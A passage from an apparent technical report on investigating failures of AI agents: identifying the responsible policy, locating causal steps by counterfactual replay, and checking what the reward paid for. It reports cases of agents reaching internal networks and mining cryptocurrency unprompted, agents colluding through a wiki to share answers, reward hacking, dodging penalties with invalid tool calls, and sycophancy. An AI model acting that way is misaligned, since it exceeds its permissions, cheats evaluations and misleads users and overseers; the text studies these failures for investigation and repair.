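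The router may also cause a failure by sending a request to the wrong model, even if each model behaves well on the requests it was built for. In systems that average the outputs of several policies, no single policy determines the action, so investigators have to treat the combination as the policy.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Developers can make a policy easier to identify by giving it a watermark. Edwards and colleagues cite *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019), which describes one scheme. The owner trains the policy to respond in a distinctive way to a secret sequence of situations, and can later run a suspect policy through the same sequence to see if it responds the same way.

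With four possible actions at each step, a policy that chose at random would match the ten-step secret response about once in a million tries. But real policies do not act at random, so the owner also has to show that ordinary policies trained for the same job do not give that response by accident.

Edwards and colleagues warn that others can tamper with a watermark or forge it. A watermark also can't stop someone from releasing a different model under a trusted company's name. If the developers mark a policy early in training and the mark survives, every later checkpoint may carry it. In an accident investigation, the watermark would then show whose policy the robot was running but not whether the robot had missed an update, unless the developers gave each release its own mark.

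A fingerprint identifies a policy by existing differences in behaviour, so nobody has to change the policy in advance. Investigators look for situations in which the candidate policies act differently, then test the suspect policy in them. If the candidates differ only in rare situations, investigators can create those situations as often as they like. For the warehouse robot, they could place a dummy in an aisle ten times. If the robot keeps its speed nine times and slows down once, the ratio in favour of the older checkpoint is 19⁸, or about 17 billion to 1.

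Black-box access is enough for this test. But the test identifies only the policy now on the robot, so investigators still have to show that the policy has not changed since the accident.

### Network alerts and the ROME agent

One real case of attribution comes from the training of ROME, a language model that Alibaba researchers built for agent tasks such as software development. *Let It Flow*, the developers' report, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

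According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its records of reinforcement-learning episodes. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model logs for those episodes, the team found the tool calls and code that had led to the traffic, though the task prompts contained no instructions to do any of this.

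The match in time would be weak evidence by itself. If agents were running code on those servers 90% of the time, the probability that ten independent alerts would all fall within those periods by chance would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the episodes took up only 5% of the time, the probability would be about one in ten trillion. The developers' account of the incident doesn't include the number of alerts or the share of time such episodes were running. The model logs are much stronger evidence because they contain the actions themselves.

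This evidence links the traffic to the agent and to particular episodes, but not to a specific checkpoint. Since the policy changes throughout reinforcement learning and the violations recurred across runs, several versions of the policy were probably involved. The account comes only from the developers, who had the firewall alerts, training records and model logs.

### The German wiki

Outside investigators from a group called the Nightingale Collective had much less evidence in 2026, when they found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-used German-language wiki. They could see the posts and the network addresses behind the edits, but not the agents' chain of thought or any of the operator's records. They concluded, in an analysis published on collusion.wiki, that the agents had been doing timed research tasks and were supposed to read the web but not write to it. The agents had used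 the wiki to share answers.

Several clues pointed to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to the company. This is weak evidence, because anyone can choose such a name. Of about 17,000 edits that appeared to come from agents, 98.5% came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. Within minutes of these edits, the same pages usually received requests from addresses attributed to ChatGPT's web-fetching tool, and an impostor could not easily fake those requests.

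These clues tie the agents to OpenAI's models, but either OpenAI or an outside customer could have run those models on Azure. The Azure addresses are about equally likely in either case, so they do little to show who ran the agents. The researchers had other reasons to think it was OpenAI. They counted more than 3,700 self-chosen agent names over six weeks, a scale that would be unusual and expensive for an outsider. They also thought the safeguards on OpenAI's public services would probably have blocked some of the agents' attempts to exploit the site.

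From 21 June, 13 addresses registered to OpenAI visited the wiki with browsing patterns that looked human. The agents stopped posting on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. If OpenAI was running the agents, its staff could have noticed the posts and ended the run. The timing alone does not rule out that a customer was running them, because OpenAI could perhaps have cut off the customer's access. The run might also have been about to end anyway.

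OpenAI confirmed its role on 5 September, the day after the first press report, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). The company wrote on X that "our agents wrote to several internet sites", as quoted in *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (The Indian Express, 2026). The German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch* that OpenAI confirmed only that the activity came from its agents and did not comment on the details.

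The outsiders had therefore identified the operator correctly, but the confirmation did not identify a policy. The researchers thought the underlying model differed from the one in the Hugging Face attack, but they could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested. If the agents were being trained, the policy may have changed during the six weeks. The thousands of agent names do not show how many policies were involved, since one policy can run many agents at once.

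Two days after its first report, Fortune (2026) described similar activity on other websites, both before and after the period covered by the original analysis. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation published its own investigation. It attributed unpublished Wikipedia edits and failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool to OpenAI's agents (Greig, 2026). It described another group of agents, which had used the tool to take notes on their tasks, only as "likely operated by OpenAI".

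## Finding the decision that caused the failure

Once investigators know which policy was running, they can look for the decision that led to the harm. That decision often comes earlier than the last action before the harm. The warehouse robot braked at step 43, but it was already too close to the worker for braking to help. Entering the aisle at half speed at step 41 would have left it enough room to stop.

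### Falls in the value estimate

An agent's value estimates can suggest where to look. If the expected return drops sharply between two steps, then either the agent chose badly or something unlucky happened afterwards. Investigators can separate the two if they have the value of the situation, v(s), and the value of the chosen action, q(s,a):

r + γ v(s′) − v(s) = [q(s,a) − v(s)] + [r + γ v(s′) − q(s,a)]

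The first bracket compares the action with what the policy does on average in that situation. The second covers what the environment did next. Suppose a robot trained with a penalty for collisions has an estimate of 6 at the junction, 2 for entering the aisle at full speed, and 1 once it is inside and the sensors show a worker. The decision accounts for 4 points of the 5-point drop, and the worker's presence accounts for the other 1.

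This method misses habitual mistakes. If the robot nearly always enters the junction at full speed, its value already reflects that habit, so the first bracket is close to zero however dangerous the action is. Investigators should therefore also compare the chosen action with the best one available.

The signal also fails when the estimate is wrong. The warehouse robot learned its estimates in a simulator where workers always stepped aside, so they would probably stay high until the collision. *Why did my AI agent lose?*, by Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, describes a similar problem in a strategy game built on StarCraft 2. At decision 12, the agent bought troops for the top half of the map, although its opponent had just added nine units at the bottom. It still rated most of its options at a 98–99% chance of winning. At decision 13, its base began to take heavy damage and its estimates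 became erratic. Two purchases that differed by a single unit of the weakest type got 98.7% and 0.5%. An investigator who looked for the first big drop would have picked decision 13, one decision too late. Nobody replayed the game with a different purchase at decision 12, though, so it is only a plausible guess that this choice lost the game.

Even an accurate value estimate may not fall when the agent makes an unsafe decision, because it predicts reward rather than safety. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driverless car that earns more reward by ignoring a stop sign, because it arrives sooner.

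### Learning which steps matter

Other methods find important steps without using the agent's own estimates. In *EDGE* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues recorded many games and their final rewards, then trained a second model to predict the reward from the recording. In this model, a neural network first summarises each step in light of the steps before it. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then captures links between steps and between whole games. Finally, a linear regression gives each time step a weight, and these weights rank the steps by importance.

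EDGE needs only the recorded states, actions and rewards, so investigators can use it without access to the policy network. But its basic version uses the same step weights for every game, so step 30 counts as much in one game as in another. To explain a particular game, Guo and colleagues also include the steps that correlate strongly with the top-ranked ones.

The EDGE paper tested the rankings by making agents act at random during the supposedly critical steps. In the video game Pong, doing this at 30 steps chosen with EDGE lowered the agent's win rate by about 65 percentage points, compared with 30 points for the best alternative method. In a simulated contest between a runner and a blocker, the difference was much smaller, with drops of 35 points for EDGE and 34 for the best alternative.

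In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) train a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. They train it to replace as many actions as possible without changing the agent's expected total reward. The important steps are the ones where the mask keeps the agent's action. In Pong, these are the steps when the ball is approaching the agent's paddle, because moving at random has little effect while the ball is flying away.

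StateMask identified critical steps more accurately than EDGE and two value-based methods in all ten games that Cheng and colleagues tried. In Pong, taking random actions at the steps StateMask chose lowered the win rate by 85 percentage points, compared with 63 for the steps EDGE chose and 0.4 for the steps with the highest value estimates. The researchers think value-based methods did worse in the more complex games because value functions tend to give neighbouring states similar values.

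In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on StateMask, simplify the training by assuming that random actions never do better on average than the trained policy. They can then train the mask to maximise reward, with a bonus for every action it randomises. They report similar accuracy and faster training. They then improve agents by restarting training from a mixture of critical states and ordinary starting points. But the assumption about random actions may be false at the step an accident investigator is looking for, because the policy may reliably do worse than random actions there. The StateMask paper had already tested a similar shortcut and found it less accurate for poorly trained agents.

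*PolicyGuard* (2026) builds on EDGE's model to defend agents against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger.

In an investigation, these methods can only narrow the search. A step can be very important even if the agent handled it correctly, as when it returns a difficult ball in Pong. Both methods measure importance by reward, so they may overlook a harmful step that did not reduce the agent's reward. StateMask may also miss steps whose good and bad effects on the reward cancel out.

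### Counterfactual replay

To find out whether a suspected step made a difference, investigators can go back to it and change it:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's memory to their state just before step t, and check them against the log.
2. Carry out a different action, a′, in place of the original action aₜ.
3. Let the same policy continue to the end, and record whether the harm occurs. Repeat from the restored state n times.
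4. Restore the same state again, carry out the original action, and run the policy forward n times.
5. Subtract the share of unchanged runs that avoided the harm from the share of changed runs that did.

If Y is 1 when a run avoids the harm and 0 otherwise, the estimated effect is:

effect(t, a′) = (1/n) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/n) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Suppose a language agent has the job of deleting old test databases. At step 6 it connects to the company's live server by mistake, and at step 9 it deletes the customer records. Investigators restore the run to just before step 6, connect the agent to the test server instead, and let it continue. The customer records survive in 14 of 20 replays. When the investigators repeat the original connection, the records survive in only 2 of 20, because the agent occasionally notices that it is on the live server. The wrong connection therefore lowers the estimated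 survival rate by 60 percentage points, from 70% to 10%.

Twenty replays of each kind give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 36 to 84 percentage points. But the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the change had no effect, at least 14 of the 16 recoveries would occur in the changed runs in only about one in 8,000 experiments.

The 14 recoveries would be hard to interpret without the unchanged reruns, because a policy that chooses its actions at random may do better on a second try by chance. If the records had survived in 13 of the 20 unchanged runs, the correction would account for only 5 percentage points. The original log can't replace these reruns because it contains a single outcome, and even a language model at temperature zero may produce a different one next time.

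The unchanged reruns also have to force the original action at step 6. If the policy could choose again, it might pick the test server on its own, which would make the correction look less effective. A third set of runs in which the policy chooses freely is still useful, because it shows how often the policy makes this mistake.

The same procedure can show that the last action was not decisive. If investigators replace the deletion at step 9 with a pause, the agent is still connected to the live server and will probably delete the records at step 10. Replay also lets investigators count real outcomes instead of relying on the value function's estimates, so they can measure the harm even if the reward function did not penalise it.

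### ReplayRCA

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use counterfactual replay to test how well language models diagnose the failures of other agents. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents use tools to look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. The tasks contain traps such as outdated policies, customers with the same name and, at the hardest level, handwritten dates in photographs. A program checks whether the final refunds, stock levels and emails are correct. To restore a run, the software repeats all the earlier actions and checks that every response matches the recording exactly.

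The test uses 62 failed runs, which average 66 steps. Each of 13 models reads the full record of a run and is told that it failed, but not why. The model then names one step and a replacement action. The original agent continues by itself five times after the replacement and five times after its own original action. Canale and Soulis use the difference in success rates as the score and call it causal repair. They remove or shorten any free text in the replacement action so that the diagnosing model can't pass instructions to the agent.

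| Diagnosing model | Causal repair (points) | Failures fixed in all five replays | Chose the step most often chosen by the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.3 | 27 | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.4 | 23 | 74% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.4 | 24 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 25 | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 18 | 84% |
| GLM 5.3 | 45.2 | 16 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.9 | 15 | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.9 | 21 | 87% |
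| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.3 | 20 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38.4 | 17 | 56% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 15 | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 15 | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 14 | 68% |

The order of the models is weak evidence of which ones perform better. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, at which Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4 instead of 32.3.

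In the unchanged reruns, Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this comparison, they would have credited a diagnosis that changed nothing with that success rate.

Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step every time cut its score from 45.2 to 28.1. But the last step was sometimes the right choice. When models chose it on their own, the agent succeeded in 90% of the continuations, mostly because the failed run had been missing only one action at the end.

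In one 44-step run, nine of the 13 models chose step 43, an email to a customer about compensation, and each of their corrections led to success in at least four of five continuations. With the email unchanged, one of five succeeded. Three other models chose step 34. Two of them had the agent look up the same order, which led to success in three of five continuations. The third had it look up a different order, and only one of five succeeded. A replay therefore tests a particular replacement as well as a step, so a failed correction does not rule out the step as the cause of the failure.

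A single diagnosis is also not very reproducible. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all the failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them. An investigator who uses a model to suggest steps should ask it several times, or ask several models, and replay all the suggestions.

Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. A supervisor could replace one action during a run, just before the agent did something irreversible, but did not know whether the run would fail. In this role, GPT-6.1 Sol's effect on the same 62 failures fell from 45.2 points to 30.6. For the other three models tested in both roles, the effect did not differ significantly between the two.

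These scores may not carry over to accident investigations. The benchmark includes a failure only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three attempts, counting the original run, and if unchanged replays succeeded at most 20% of the time. These criteria would exclude a rare accident, which is harder to study because most unchanged replays end well. Also, 41 of the 62 failures came from one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

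### Comparing diagnoses with human labels

An earlier benchmark, Who&When, uses human judgement instead of replay. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failed runs from 127 systems in which several language agents work together. Three experts read 184 failure logs and marked the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. The work took them more than 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels. They discussed those cases until they agreed.

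Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest. The definition is counterfactual, but the experts had to imagine the corrected run.

Language models did poorly at matching the labels. The best method for finding the responsible agent gave the model the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step gave the model the log one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time, while picking steps at random would average about 11.6%. Most of these results come from GPT-4o, which is much less capable than the models in ReplayRCA, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

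The two benchmarks also measure different things. Suppose an agent fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. ReplayRCA accepts a correction at either step if the agent then succeeds. Who&When accepts only the step the experts chose, which under its rule should be step 5. Its score measures more directly where a failure began, but it depends on the experts being right. ReplayRCA shows that an intervention works without showing that the failure started at that step.

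A simple guess can also score well against labels. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 study by Naagarajan and Streif, who found that always naming the last step was correct 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks, but did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay. For an actual accident, investigators could have experts propose candidate steps and then test them by replay.

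### When several steps matter

Philosophers and computer scientists use the term "actual causation" for what caused one particular event, as opposed to what generally causes events of that kind. The simplest test is whether the event would have happened without the suspected cause. Counterfactual replay is a statistical version of this test.

The test works poorly when more than one error is enough to cause the harm. If an agent issues wrong refunds at steps 20 and 35, correcting either one leaves the other, so neither appears to have caused the failure. This may explain the five runs, out of 62 in ReplayRCA, that no model repaired with a single action. Definitions of actual causation that follow Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl handle such cases by considering changes to several events together. Investigators can do the same by correcting both refunds in one replay.

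They may then want to divide the responsibility between the steps. According to Canale and Soulis, Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the difference each correction makes over every order in which the corrections could be added. So far, it has been validated only on synthetic models. The averages can also hide an important distinction:

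| Steps corrected | Success if both corrections are necessary | Success if either correction is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| First only | 0% | 80% |
| Second only | 0% | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |
| Shapley value of each step | 40 points | 40 points |

Investigators should therefore report the success rates for each combination along with the shares.

A later decision can also hide the effect of an earlier one. Suppose investigators replay the accident with the warehouse robot entering the aisle at half speed, but the policy accelerates at the next step, step 42, and the robot still hits the worker. The replay shows no effect, even though the robot's entry speed contributed to the real collision. With Halpern and Pearl's approach, investigators can hold other events as they were in the accident, when the robot did not change speed at step 42. If they make it do the same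 in the replay, it stays at half speed and can stop in time.

Letting the policy continue freely shows whether it would have caused a collision anyway, while holding the later action fixed shows whether the entry speed contributed to this one. But recorded actions may make no sense after a change, because a real agent would have responded to the new situation. For this reason, Guo and colleagues let the agent finish the game by itself in their tests.

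### Unlikely actions and lost states

The policy may also be very unlikely to take the replacement action. If the warehouse robot slows down at the junction with probability 0.0001, a successful replay shows that the collision was still avoidable at that point, but not that this policy had any realistic chance of avoiding it. Investigators can report the replacement's probability with the result, or sample replacements from the policy's own action probabilities. An unusual action may also lead to situations the policy never met in training, where it behaves erratically. A poor result may then reflect the unfamiliar situation more than the replacement action.

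If none of the policy's likely actions at a given step would have prevented the harm, an unlucky choice at that step doesn't explain the accident. Investigators then have to ask why the policy favours harmful actions there, or look for an earlier step where its likely actions still led to different outcomes.

The most serious practical difficulty is that investigators can't restore the real world. They can't put the worker back at the crossing or unsend an agent's emails. ReplayRCA can restore its runs exactly because its entire world is a small data structure and its tools always respond the same way. Canale and Soulis suggest that the method would transfer to databases and virtual machines, but have not shown this.

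Investigators may be able to rebuild part of the state from records. Canale and Soulis describe SymTrace, a 2026 method by Luan and colleagues that reconstructs a run from its logs up to a chosen point, then generates the rest again. Zolfagharian and colleagues say that simulators are often unavoidable for physical systems, because operators cannot easily record enough unsafe situations. They add that accurate simulators need a lot of computing power.

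A simulator can also contain the flaw that caused the accident. If investigators replay the warehouse collision in the original training simulator, the simulated worker steps aside and every run ends safely, whatever the robot does at step 41, so they might wrongly conclude that its speed made no difference. The unchanged reruns can help catch this mistake. If none of them reproduces the collision, either the accident was very rare or the simulator is missing something that mattered in the real warehouse. Investigators need to find out which before they trust the changed runs.

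## What the reward paid for

Replay can show that entering the aisle at full speed led to the warehouse collision, but not why the robot had learned to enter at that speed. To find out, investigators should check how much reward this behaviour earned in training.

### The return test

Investigators use the reward function actually used in training to score both what the agent did in the incident and what its designers wanted it to do. If the incident behaviour has at least as high a return as the intended one, the reward function may have caused the failure, because training would have encouraged the incident behaviour or at least not discouraged it. If the incident behaviour has a lower return, investigators should instead suspect goal misgeneralisation, poor exploration or unfinished learning.

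Investigators should start both behaviours from the same situation and average over many rollouts if the outcome varies. They also have to decide where to run the test. Suppose the warehouse robot received a reward of 10 for a delivery and −50 for a collision, which ended the run, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the training simulator, where workers always stepped aside, a robot that kept its speed delivered on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29. A robot that slowed down delivered on the fifth, for a return of 0.9⁴ × 10, or 6.56. The real worker did not step aside, and under the same reward function a collision on the third step has a return of 0.9² × (−50), or −40.5. The reward function ranks the two behaviours correctly when the events are realistic, so the developers need to fix the simulator rather than the reward code.

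Investigators need to show that the incident behaviour itself scored well, not just that the reward function could have been exploited. According to *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, if the agent may choose among all possible probabilistic policies, two reward functions can be safe from this kind of exploitation only if one of them is constant. Almost any practical reward function therefore has some exploit.

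### The boat race

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course.

Some made-up numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose one boat finishes after 100 steps and gets a bonus of 100 points. Another never finishes, but circles a group of targets and gets 10 points every five steps forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, their returns are:

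Finishing: 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 100 ≈ 37

Circling: 10 × (0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + …) = 10 × 0.99⁵ / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 194

The circling boat is ahead after 25 steps, when its discounted total reaches 43. If the finishing boat also hits a 10-point target every ten steps on the way, its return rises to about 97, still only half the circling boat's return. Without those targets, the finishing bonus would have to be more than about 530 for finishing to be the better choice.

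The real agent did much the same. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how it found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more than human players on average. That comparison alone doesn't show that the reward was at fault, because the humans may have been trying to win the race rather than collect points. But OpenAI also says that the agent scored more than was possible by completing the course normally. This result implicates the reward, and OpenAI could establish it without looking inside the network.

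### When the intended behaviour scores higher

Sometimes the reward favoured the right behaviour but the agent did something else. The agent may have needed more training, or it may never have tried the right behaviour, in which case the reward could not have reinforced it.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to recognise because the agent can look fully trained. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as competent pursuit of an undesired goal that leads to good performance in training but bad performance in new situations. It can happen even if the designers specified the reward correctly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts it with capability misgeneralisation, in which the policy acts incompetently in new conditions. A robot that fails to recognise workers in dim light shows capability misgeneralisation, while one that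 recognises them and drives round them to deliver to the wrong station may have learned the wrong goal. The difference affects the repair, because improving an agent's planning can make matters worse if its goal is wrong.

In such a case, the two behaviours may earn exactly the same return throughout training and come apart only later. Investigators can therefore learn more by running the return test twice:

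| Incident behaviour in training conditions | Incident behaviour in the incident's conditions | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at least as well | Scores at least as well | The reward function |
| Scores at least as well | Scores worse | A training environment that hid the difference, perhaps leading to goal misgeneralisation |
| Scores worse | Scores worse | Exploration, or training that stopped too soon |
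| Scores worse | Scores at least as well | A reward function that fails in new conditions, if the agent was still learning |

The table gives only a starting point, since more than one thing can go wrong.

### Splitting the reward into components

If a reward is a sum of several terms, the difference between two returns is the sum of the differences in each term. Investigators can use this to see which terms increased the return from the incident behaviour.

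The search agent that Verma trained, whose score rose as its answers got worse, had a reward with five components. It earned points for correctness, measured by how much its answer overlapped with the right one (the F1 score), and for grounding, meaning that the retrieved text supported the answer. It lost points for making many searches, repeating queries and producing malformed tool calls. At step 1,000, its grounding score was about 88% and it made about one query per question, so it looked like an economical, careful researcher. The following made-up figures show how such an agent can do better by answering less accurately:

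| Component | Thorough search | One quick search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Grounding | 0.15 | 0.30 | +0.15 |
| Cost of searches | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Repeated queries | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Malformed calls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.65 | +0.10 |

Investigators can then remove one reward component at a time. Without the grounding term, the thorough search scores 0.40 and the quick search 0.35. Without the search cost, the two tie. Without the penalty for repeated queries, the quick search still scores higher, so that penalty isn't needed to explain the result.

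Verma did not suspect the reward's structure at first. When training collapsed at step 1,302, the agent's outputs had become so long that the software was cutting them off, so Verma doubled the maximum length. The collapse came back at step 1,416. Verma then changed the formula so that the other components would count for little unless the answer was correct:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (sum of the other components)

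Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so the multiplier is 0 for an F1 score of 0 and about 0.73 for a perfect answer. In the example, the thorough search now scores 0.58 and the quick one 0.46. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped. This is better evidence that the old formula was at fault than the failed change in length, which only ruled out one alternative. But the new formula scales down penalties as well as bonuses, so a completely wrong answer scores the same after twenty searches as after one.

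### Errors in graders and environments

A reward function can look correct and still produce the wrong incentives, because other software controls its inputs and how its scores are used. According to Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, the company originally discarded training examples in which its coding model, Composer, had made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since those attempts never earned a negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure −1, an attempt with valid calls and a 20% chance of success averages −0.6, while a discarded attempt counts as 0. An investigator who read only the reward function would miss this. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

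Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, report many errors of this kind. They trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work in teams of up to nine agents, using 147 environments. Every one to three days, they audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. By the end they had merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. These were some of the problems:

| Problem | Environments with a fix |
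|---|---|
| The agent could see reference answers, marking criteria or test details | 60 |
| Technical failures ended sessions early | 49 |
| The grader gave wrong marks, or nobody could pass the task | 34 |
| One constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| The agent used an existing tool for work it was supposed to do itself | 15 |
| The agent could recover a solution from its surroundings | 14 |
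| The reward favoured something irrelevant, such as making more tool calls | 11 |
| A language model acting as grader failed to give a proper verdict | 11 |
| The agent stored answers to known test cases | 2 |

The categories overlap, and the counts show where the developers fixed something rather than how often agents exploited it. Some audits give the size of the incentive. In one coding environment, the 24 of 66 sessions that obtained a published solution scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. This comparison is close to a return test, although the 24 sessions may have had different tasks from the rest.

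Identical scores can also reveal a faulty reward. In another environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the same score, which an agent could get by giving the same answer to every case. That score was 75% of the best honest result. Zarov and colleagues therefore recommend scoring trivial policies, such as one that does nothing or always gives the same answer, and making sure they get about zero. Investigators can run this test without knowing anything about the incident.

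Ordinary accuracy fails this check if most cases have the same answer. Suppose 93% of test cases are invalid and the agent has to tell valid from invalid ones. An agent that rejects everything is right 93% of the time. One of the fixes in *Avalon-M1* uses a measure called Youden's J instead:

J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

Rejecting everything now scores 0 + 1 − 1, or 0, and tossing a coin also averages 0.

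False zeros are another problem. If a session crashes without a score, developers can repeat or drop it. But if a fault in the environment produces a zero, training treats it as a real outcome. Zarov and colleagues warn that such zeros correlate with behaviour and so bias what the agent learns. Suppose careful, long answers are correct 80% of the time, but the grader times out on half of them and returns zero. Long answers then earn 0.4 on average. Short answers are correct 50% of the time and earn 0.5, so training will favour them.

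If investigators repeated the return test with a repaired grader, they would get 0.8 for long answers and 0.5 for short ones, and might wrongly conclude that the reward did not cause the failure. They should compare the recomputed rewards with those recorded during training, because a mismatch would suggest a fault in the grader used in training.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

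OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change in behaviour to a shift in the balance between reward signals. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

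Changing the weights on reward signals can reverse the ranking of two answers, even if each signal's scores stay the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer ranks higher on the primary signal alone. If user ratings make up 40% of the total, the flattering answer ranks higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The order switches once user ratings make up more than a third of the total.

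OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, but none of its release checks specifically measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare versions on a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Those tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so they partly measured the same thing as the new reward signal and were poorly suited to revealing its flaw. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

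OpenAI seems to have inferred the cause mainly from what had changed and what it knew about user feedback. It calls the explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change may have contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives scores for frank and flattering answers under the old and new rewards, or describes an attempt to retrain the model without the new signal. Going back to the earlier version could show that the update introduced the problem, but not which part caused it.

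### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

OpenAI came closer to a proper return test a year later, when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a first clue in the "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

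The investigators then compared reinforcement-learning outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the scores were unrelated to creature mentions, this would happen in about half. But the creature outputs may also have been more playful in general, and the signal may have been rewarding playfulness. Investigators could check this by replacing only the creature words and scoring the same outputs again.

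The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, so it did not fully explain why the models also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the habit had spread from the personality training. Model outputs reused as examples in later training may have reinforced the habit.

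### Inferring a missing reward

Outside investigators may not have the reward code. They can use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer a reward function from the agent's behaviour. They record many trajectories, assume a rule for how the agent would act on a given reward, and search for a reward function that would produce the recorded behaviour under that rule. The simplest rule is that the agent always acts optimally. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, makes each action's probability proportional to exp(β A(s,a)), where A(s,a) compares the action's value with that of the best one available, and β sets how strongly the agent prefers better actions.

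Neither rule leads to a unique answer. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward fits any behaviour under the first rule. Potential-based shaping provides a less trivial example. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, with 0 for final states, and add this to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state. Every run from the same start therefore changes by the same amount. Consider a smaller warehouse with γ = 0.9, where the short aisle takes two steps and the long way three. Let Φ be 2 at the junction, 4 in the short aisle, and 1 and then 3 along the long way:

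| Route | Original return | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Short aisle | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 1.6 + 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 7 |
| Long way | 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 | −1.1 + 0.9 × 1.7 + 0.9² × (10 − 3) = 6.1 |

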